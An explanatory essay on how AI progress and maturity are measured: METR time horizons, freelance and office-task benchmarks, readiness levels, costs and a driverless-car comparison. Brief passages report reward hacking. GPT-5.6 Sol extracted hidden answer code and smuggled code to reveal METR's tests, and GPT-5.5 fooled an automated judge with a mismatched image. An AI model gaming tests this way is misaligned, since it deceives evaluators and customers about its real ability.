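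Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes under the corrected method. As Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody can tell from this figure whether progress had sped up. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours".

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR chose easy tasks, every model's horizon is too long, but the slope hardly changes. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, models would reach a one-month horizon only 3.3 doublings later than projected, or a little under two years at the long-run rate.

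### Marcus's objection to the 50 percent bar

When METR added Mythos to its graph, some commentators said the model had broken it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Mythos had exceeded the range of the tasks only at a 50 percent success rate, which he called arbitrary, and that the tasks still left plenty of room to measure progress at 80 or 95 percent. He thinks unreliability is the main problem with generative AI, and that a graph of 50 percent success can't show whether that problem is going away.

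METR uses 50 percent mostly for statistical reasons. The information one attempt provides about the curve is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 percent and about 0.01 at 99 percent. Estimating the curve equally well near 99 percent therefore takes about 25 times as many attempts. The choice also made little difference to the measured speed of progress. In the 2025 paper, horizons doubled every 204 days at 80 percent and every 207 days at 50 percent.

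The 50% bar is also stricter than it sounds, since METR's contractors failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks. A tool that works half the time can be very useful if its output is quick to check.

But Marcus is right when it comes to judging maturity. The 80 percent horizon doubles as quickly as the 50 percent horizon, but it was still four to six times shorter in the 2025 paper. Kwa largely agrees, writing that a horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some work isn't worth automating below a 98 percent success rate.

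### Estimating the horizon at 99 percent

It is tempting to work out a 99 percent horizon from the published figures. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. Putting both into METR's formula gives the slope:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\frac{\ln(289/27)}{\ln 4}\approx 1.71$$

The horizon at 95 percent is then $289\times(1/19)^{1.71}$, or about 1.9 minutes. At 99 percent it is $289\times(1/99)^{1.71}$, or about seven seconds.

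The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He supposed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task contains. Its chance of finishing then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50 percent horizon as the half-life:

$$p=2^{-t/h},\qquad T_p=h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps and one failed step ruined the whole task. An agent with a one in two chance of finishing Monday's work would have a one in four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

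| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 95% | 1.9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The curves diverge because Ord's has only one adjustable number. Once the 50 percent horizon is fixed, the 80 percent horizon has to be about a third of it for every model. The logistic curve has a second number, $\beta$, which the 27-minute figure sets. On short tasks, halving the length roughly halves the failures under Ord's formula, but removes only about a third of them under the logistic formula with Opus 4.5's slope. A user who wants very few failures therefore has to choose much shorter tasks under the logistic formula than under Ord's.

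The 80 percent figure for Opus 4.5 counts against Ord's curve. His formula implies that the model should pass 94 percent of 27-minute tasks, but it passes 80 percent according to METR's fit, and tasks of that length are well inside the range that the suite covers. Ord predicted that the 50 and 80 percent horizons would differ by a factor of three, but for Opus 4.5 they differ by a factor of nearly 11. His idea had looked better for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons of 59 and 15 minutes differ by a factor of four.

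This is not decisive, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve and lower the 80 percent horizon. The Opus 4.5 figures also predate the March correction, so part of the gap may come from the mistake it fixed.

But even with the corrected method, Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. Errors in the human times also exaggerate the gap. METR's rough adjustment for them reduces the factor from about ten to six, which is still twice what Ord's formula gives.

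Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out. In terms of the 50 percent horizon it is

$$p=2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

When $\kappa$ is 1, this is Ord's curve. When it is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This result led Ord to stop assuming a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

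To see what $\kappa$ does, suppose three workers have the same 50 percent horizon but different values of $\kappa$, and each attempts one task a tenth as long as that horizon and another ten times as long.

| $\kappa$ | Success on a task a tenth as long | Success on a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 93% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (a typical AI model) | 84% | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 20% |

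People may be better at correcting their mistakes, as Hamilton suggests, but Ord had already pointed out another explanation. The human figures pool people of different ability, and the weaker ones drop out early. The group's failure rate would then fall over time even if each person's stayed constant. Pooling tasks that differ in difficulty per minute has the same effect on the AI figures.

The seven seconds and the four minutes are both extrapolated far beyond the success rates at which the data can test the curves. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long.

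Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, but the whole suite has 228. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2 percent were impossible, no model could score above 98 percent and every model's 99 percent horizon would appear to be zero.

A forecast of maturity depends on the choice of curve. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days and the curves keep their shape, the 99 percent horizon on Ord's curve would take about 2.2 years to reach the 289 minutes that Opus 4.5 managed at 50 percent. It would take about 4.1 years on the logistic curve.

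### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. METR (2026) reported in February that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30 hours. Since May, METR has warned that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

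Because there are so few long tasks, the curve at that end depends heavily on results for short ones. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than its real performance, yet its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50 percent at a shorter task length.

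The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain as well. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. It believes 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated, because overestimated tasks are more likely to be among them. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60 percent.

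A few tasks can also change the result a lot. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over seven, and nearly all of the difference comes from four machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on the published tasks, and the model is good at similar tasks elsewhere, so a leak probably doesn't explain the difference.

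### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would run.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
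|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The first is probably the most relevant to a customer, who gets nothing from a program that passes its tests by copying the answers. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

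### Work outside the suite

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen.

Task lengths also depend on whose time METR counts. On problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code, and the AI models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. So a "two-hour task" may take an experienced employee less than half an hour.

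METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the headline result in the 2025 paper should have come from the messier half of the tasks, of which no model passed more than 30 percent. Those models are now old, and Kwa and colleagues found that scores were rising about as fast on the messy half as on the tidy half. But both halves used automatic scoring, so the comparison can't show how models do when people disagree about what counts as success.

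METR has since moved towards work of that kind. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

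Models did worse at tasks that call for judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The second result depends on the opinion of METR's own researchers, since no program could have scored the designs.

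## Checking the tests against reliability, cost and use

Anyone deciding whether to give work to an AI model needs to know what each finished job will cost and how often the model will get it wrong. Benchmark scores and time horizons don't help much with either. In 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao argued on the social network Mathstodon that people turn to such questions as a technology matures. They start by caring about who achieved something, and later care more about how much money and expertise it takes to repeat it and how much harm it might cause.

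Tao gives aviation as an example of a technology that made this change. The Wrights' flight in 1903 and Charles Lindbergh's solo crossing of the Atlantic in 1927 were famous firsts, but it took decades of unglamorous work on jets, airports and logistics, starting in the 1950s, to make the crossing safe and affordable for ordinary people. His counterexample is the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon in 1969 at enormous expense. A mission in its successor, Artemis, may cost tens of billions of dollars, although Artemis is meant to carry more and stay longer.

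Six of Apollo's seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded, a good engineering record for something so difficult. The technology stayed immature because each trip took a government's budget and a large staff of specialists. Tao's contrast doesn't explain why the cost never fell, but part of the reason may be that Moon trips had so few customers. NASA stopped after the sixth landing, whereas airlines had millions of passengers to pay for improvements.

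### Readiness levels

Most spacecraft can't be repaired after launch, so space agencies had to judge whether a technology was mature long before anyone asked that about AI. In 1974 Stan Sadin of NASA devised a numbered scale of *readiness levels*, which the agency later extended to nine. The levels range from an observed scientific principle to a system that has worked on real missions.

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale by adding a level 0 for theory and a review between consecutive levels. The numbers in the table match only roughly.

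| Level | NASA | Machine learning | What the reviewers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | An idea with its mathematics worked out | Whether it is sound and new |
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Small experiments on sample data | Scientific rigour |
| 2 | A use proposed | Tests in simulated conditions | Whether others can reproduce the claims |
| 3 | Proof of concept by experiment | Prototype code that others can maintain | Software practice and documentation |
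| 4 | Parts work in a laboratory | A trial on real data from an intended use | Usefulness, data quality, privacy and security |
| 5 | Parts work in realistic conditions | A working part of a larger application | Earlier tests, and what the product must do |
| 6 | Prototype works in realistic conditions | Code fit for customers | Code quality and legal compliance |
| 7 | Prototype works in space | Connected to existing systems | Data supply and tests of critical situations |
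| 8 | Finished system passes its tests | Final form works in expected conditions | Every requirement |
| 9 | Proven on real missions | In use and monitored | Whether it still works, at regular intervals |

The reviewers change as the project advances. At level 0, review by the head of the research team is enough. Engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 everyone with a stake in the product has a representative. Lavin and colleagues want it to be hard for a project to move past level 5, because that is where an organisation commits money to turning research into a product. They say many teams skip this level.

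A system's level is that of its least mature part. For example, a translation service with a well-tested website and a level 4 model is at level 4.

Reviewers can also send a system, or one part of it, back to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a *switchback*. Whatever is sent back must pass the intervening reviews again. This happened in a NASA project that used AI to pick out meteors in video from hundreds of cameras. The team was almost ready to deploy a new version when it tried a way of learning from unlabelled video. The results were promising, but the team sent that feature back to level 7 so that the rest of the release could go ahead. Any change to a system already in use must also go back to level 7 or earlier.

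A deployed system can get worse even if nobody changes it. Customers may start behaving differently, or a supplier may change the format of its data, so that the model's inputs no longer resemble the data it was trained on. Level 9 therefore includes monitoring.

There is little evidence that this scale improves projects. Lavin and colleagues describe several projects that used it and say what would probably have gone wrong without it, but they don't compare them with similar projects that didn't use it. A system's level also depends on which reviews it has passed, so a bad system can advance if the reviews are undemanding.

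### Rating a legal assistant

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying customers. Suppose a law firm wants to use it to draft documents and asks three judges to rate its readiness level.

The first judge gives the model a 9 because it is on sale and thousands of people rely on it every day. The second gives it a 4. In a legal test called Harvey LAB, the model has to find the relevant facts in several documents and meet every requirement of a detailed brief. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that an answer with an invented citation or any other serious factual error scores zero on the main measure. Astra passed 15 percent of the assignments, which shows that it can sometimes do the work, but not that its results are safe to file unread.

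The third judge assigns level 7. The firm tested its procedures with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and replacing the model changes a system in use. The new combination doesn't qualify for a higher level until the firm has repeated its tests.

The judges are rating different things (a general-purpose chatbot, an unsupervised lawyer, and one firm's way of working), so more data about the model wouldn't settle their disagreement. A readiness level means little unless it comes with a description of the job and who checks the output.

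### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. The researchers bought past work from freelancers, mostly through the hiring site Upwork, along with the client's brief and files. They kept 240 projects, including floor plans, animated advertisements, jewellery designs and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and half had cost more than $200. The averages are higher, 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

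An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three evaluators decide by majority vote, with 94 percent agreement.

In October 2025 the best agent passed six of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had passed 38, or 15.8 percent, by mid-2026. With a sample of this size, Fable 5's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 21 percent, so the rise is too big to be chance.

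Part of the improvement came from changes to the harness rather than the models. The early agents could spend up to $30 on a project. The limit is now $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent has a day to finish and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The testers also added a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out.

Of the failures Scale AI analysed, 46 percent involved poor quality, such as childish drawings, and 36 percent involved missing or unfinished work. Some projects failed in more than one way. The early successes were mostly in sound editing, logos, reports and finding data.

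People still have to do the judging. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, for which its average score was about right. But it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, while human evaluators gave it 6.3 percent. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge could be fooled. The client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of the room, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't match it. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see the mismatch, but AI agents are still bad at using 3D software. The automated judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it might be good enough for comparing them.

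The index's results also make time horizons harder to apply outside programming. Programming tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but on the index's projects a model's success rate did not fall as the human time rose. For example, an AI can produce a digital painting in minutes that would take an artist hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. An architect therefore can't use a time horizon measured on software to decide which jobs to give to AI.

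### Office tasks

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, gives far more favourable results. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals then compared a model's answer with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model won or tied just under half the time. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 reached 71 percent in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 reached 83 percent in March 2026.

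GPT-5.2 passed only 2.5 percent of the Remote Labor Index. One reason for the gap with GDPval is that GDPval's tasks come with detailed instructions, while the Index's freelance briefs leave more unsaid, as Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out. But Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the job, so this difference can be exaggerated. The kind of work probably matters more, since GDPval has a lot of documents and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects have a lot of design, video and 3D modelling.

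Neither test is a fair sample of paid work. The Remote Labor Index leaves out some programming work because clients can't easily judge it on the testers' website, though AI does this work well. It also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, which may be harder for AI. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they think even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a profession, because the tasks are too neatly separated from the rest of a job.

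GDPval results have also become harder for outsiders to follow. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes report of October 2026. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on an internal successor, GDPval v2, where it scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra with 22 percent less output. Because the new test is private, outsiders can't check this gain or compare it with scores on the original GDPval.

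A simpler check is to give a model your own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "a new standard for professional work". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on its own capabilities index. Epoch AI is a small research organisation and hardly typical of employers, but its staff, unlike most benchmark designers, knew exactly what good work would look like.

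### Getting it right every time

A model that does a task correctly once may fail on another attempt. One of the tests in OpenAI's November launch, AA-AnalystAgent, consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reported that Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

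The average score on a single attempt could be quite different. If Astra always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, its average is also 62.5 percent. If every question is equally hard and the attempts are independent, the chance $p$ of a correct answer satisfies

$$p^5=0.625,\qquad p\approx 0.91.$$

The true average is somewhere between these two figures. A company could truthfully advertise 91 percent, but an analyst who had to produce the same report every month would get less reliable results than that figure suggests. Repeated attempts cost five times as much to run, but they are well worth it for anyone judging maturity.

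A dependable model also has to stay within the limits that people set for it. Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably do so in internal tests.

### What a finished task costs

Developers usually pay for AI by the *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a job, because models differ greatly in how many tokens they use.

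GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost 20 percent less than its predecessor's, which alone would have cut the average cost of a task in Artificial Analysis's combined index from $6.24 to $4.99. The actual cost was $4.00, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), because the new model also writes less and OpenAI cut the price of rereading stored text by 60 percent. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released the same day, matched the old Astra's score for $1.01 a task, so the price of that level of performance fell by about five-sixths in under three months.

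Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of five to ten a year. The best models don't necessarily get cheaper at that rate, because developers use the savings to attempt harder tasks.

Even the cost per task leaves out failures. If a model costs $a$ per attempt, a person's check costs $v$, and a share $s$ of attempts succeed, then each success costs

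$$\frac{a+v}{s}.$$

The legal test is a good example because its pass rates are low. The first two columns of figures come from OpenAI's comparison, as given in Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*. The last two show the formula's results, first if checking is free and then if checking each draft costs $100 of a lawyer's time.

| Model | Drafts that pass | Cost per draft | Cost per pass, free checking | Cost per pass, $100 checks |
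|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | $39.84 | $553 | $1,942 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15% | $6.35 | $42 | $709 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 11.1% | $1.92 | $17 | $918 |

Sol is the cheapest if nobody has to read the drafts. Once a lawyer's check costs more than about $11, Astra is cheaper, because its higher pass rate saves the lawyer's time. At $100 a check, the model accounts for only 6 percent of the cost of an Astra draft, so making it free would save little. OpenAI chose these tests and compared its own models with a rival's, so the gap between the companies' models may be smaller on other work.

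Mazeika and colleagues have a measure of savings for the freelance projects, which they call *autoflation*. If $H_i$ is what the freelancer charged for project $i$, and $A_i$ is the cost of the cheapest AI agent that completed it, the saving is

$$1-\frac{\sum_i \min(H_i,A_i)}{\sum_i H_i}.$$

When no agent completed the project, $A_i$ is infinite and the client pays the freelancer. This measure leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if clients knew in advance which projects the AI could do.

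A client who doesn't know has to try the AI, check the result and hire a freelancer if it is no good. On average that costs $a+v+(1-s)H$, which is less than the freelancer's price $H$ only if

$$a+v<sH.$$

At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 percent and an average project price of $633, running the AI and checking its work must together cost less than $100 a project for the client to save money. The budget for Fable 5 alone was up to $150 a project, though most attempts used less. A company that gives AI every project could easily lose money, even if the model costs far less per hour than a person. Clients could do much better by giving AI only the kinds of work it is good at.

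### How many firms use AI

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of American firms, the share that reported using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026. Gross and colleagues studied cars, televisions and other inventions, and counted a technology as widely used once its use reached 20 percent of its eventual peak. If nearly every firm ends up using AI, American firms have just passed that threshold.

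But the census figure is generous, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or AI runs the whole billing department. Gross and colleagues counted cars on the road, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be the amount of work it does.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, large organisations were much more likely than a year earlier to be scaling up AI agents, but the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Many of the agents may not work well. They may also work well without raising profits, because when every firm in an industry buys the same useful tool, competition can lower prices and pass the savings on to customers. Profits are therefore weak evidence of whether the tool is dependable.

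### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a longer record than language models, and their failures are easier to count. They also have an example of each kind of milestone: a feat, a buyer's specification and a paid service.

In 1987 a van that Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had filled with cameras and computers drove itself along an empty stretch of motorway at up to 96 kilometres an hour. In 1995 one of his later cars travelled from Munich to Denmark and back in ordinary traffic, covering more than 1,700 kilometres and driving itself for about 95 percent of the distance. The car still needed a person, who drove the other 5 percent, more than 80 kilometres, and had to be ready to take over at any moment.

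DARPA, the research agency of the US military, then made the problem a contest. In its first desert race, in 2004, the best vehicle covered a little over seven miles of a course of about 140. Five vehicles finished the next year's race. In 2007 the agency moved the contest to a closed air force base in California, where the cars had to drive 60 miles in six hours, obey traffic laws and cope with one another and human drivers. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course. The winner, from Carnegie Mellon University, averaged about 14 miles an hour. Two other finalists collided at low speed.

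Waymo, which began as a Google project, started charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018, with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public.

| Milestone | Year | Years since 1987 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway drive | 1987 | 0 | Other traffic |
| Munich to Denmark and back | 1995 | 8 | Driving without a person ready to take over |
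| DARPA's city course | 2007 | 20 | Public roads and pedestrians |
| Paid rides with a safety driver | 2018 | 31 | An empty driver's seat |
| Driverless rides for the public | 2020 | 33 | Most roads and most weather |

The start date is open to dispute here too. A Japanese car followed painted road markings at up to 30 kilometres an hour in 1977, which would make the last interval 43 years. With either start date, paid driverless rides took far longer to arrive than paid air travel, which started ten years after the Wrights' first flight. The comparison is a little unfair to cars, because the first airline passengers accepted a risk that no city would accept from a taxi, and the airline had no cheap existing air service to compete with, whereas driverless taxis compete with human-driven ones.

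A paid service didn't guarantee success. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco by the middle of 2022. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's permit, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the service. A list of driverless milestones that included only Waymo would omit Cruise's failure.

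The best evidence on safety is a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles in four American cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries, and 96 percent fewer intersection crashes that caused any injury. Waymo's own researchers wrote the paper, but the journal's referees reviewed the methods, and American regulators require companies to report such crashes.

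The distance is too short to compare deaths. Human drivers in the United States kill about 1.26 people, themselves included, per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as deadly, the chance of no deaths at all in 56.7 million miles would be

$$e^{-0.0126\times 56.7}\approx 49\%.$$

Driving that distance without a death would therefore be almost no evidence that a fleet was less deadly than human drivers. By the rule of thumb for trials without a failure, the fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death before we could be 95 percent confident of that. These figures are also national, while Waymo's miles were mostly on city streets, where traffic is slower.

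Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that driverless cars have reached "mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records". The claim about safety is fair, but whether deployment is "mass-scale" depends on the comparison. Ordinary cars far outnumber Waymo's taxis even in San Francisco, and the service covers only parts of certain cities.

Driverless cars are weakest on cost and independence. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, lost more than $4 billion in 2024 on the group of experimental businesses that includes Waymo. Nobody can buy one of Waymo's cars and run it without the company, and a car's software can request guidance from Waymo's staff in unclear situations. The Army required the Wrights to train other pilots in 1909. A comparable test for Waymo would be for a taxi firm to run the cars in a city where Waymo had no employees.

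### Signs of maturity so far

Image recognition has had the most time to mature of the three technologies in the table below. Phones use it to sort photographs, and factories use it to inspect parts. It still needs care when people use it in new surroundings. Lavin and colleagues' system for finding defects in manufactured goods needed a different balance between false alarms and missed defects at each site. In Australia and New Zealand, the meteor cameras' software misclassified fireflies and other insects as meteors. Medicine has been harder still, and Lavin and colleagues cite a review that found no model fit for use with patients among more than 2,000 studies applying machine learning to COVID-19.

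The entries are judgements, and those for language models depend most on the job. For example, someone who uses AI to write code and has good automatic tests for it could reasonably mark the first and third rows as met.

| Sign | Image recognition | Language models | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are rare enough for the job | Met for narrow, fixed tasks | Partly met, mainly where checking is quick | Partly met: fewer injuries than with human drivers, but too few miles to judge deaths |
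| It keeps working in new conditions | Partly met: new sites need new tests | Partly met: a wide range of work, with uneven results | Partly met: companies add cities one at a time |
| It is cheaper than the alternative, counting failures and checks | Met for routine sorting and inspection | Partly met: checking can cost far more than the model | Unmet: no public evidence that fares cover the costs |
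| It works without its makers | Met: users can run and retrain free models | Partly met: most customers depend on a model that its maker hosts and replaces | Unmet: Waymo supports its cars remotely |
| People have paid for it for at least five years | Met | Met: OpenAI has sold access since 2020 | Met in Phoenix |
| It is in wide use | Met | Partly met: 22 percent of American firms use some form of AI | Unmet: parts of certain cities |
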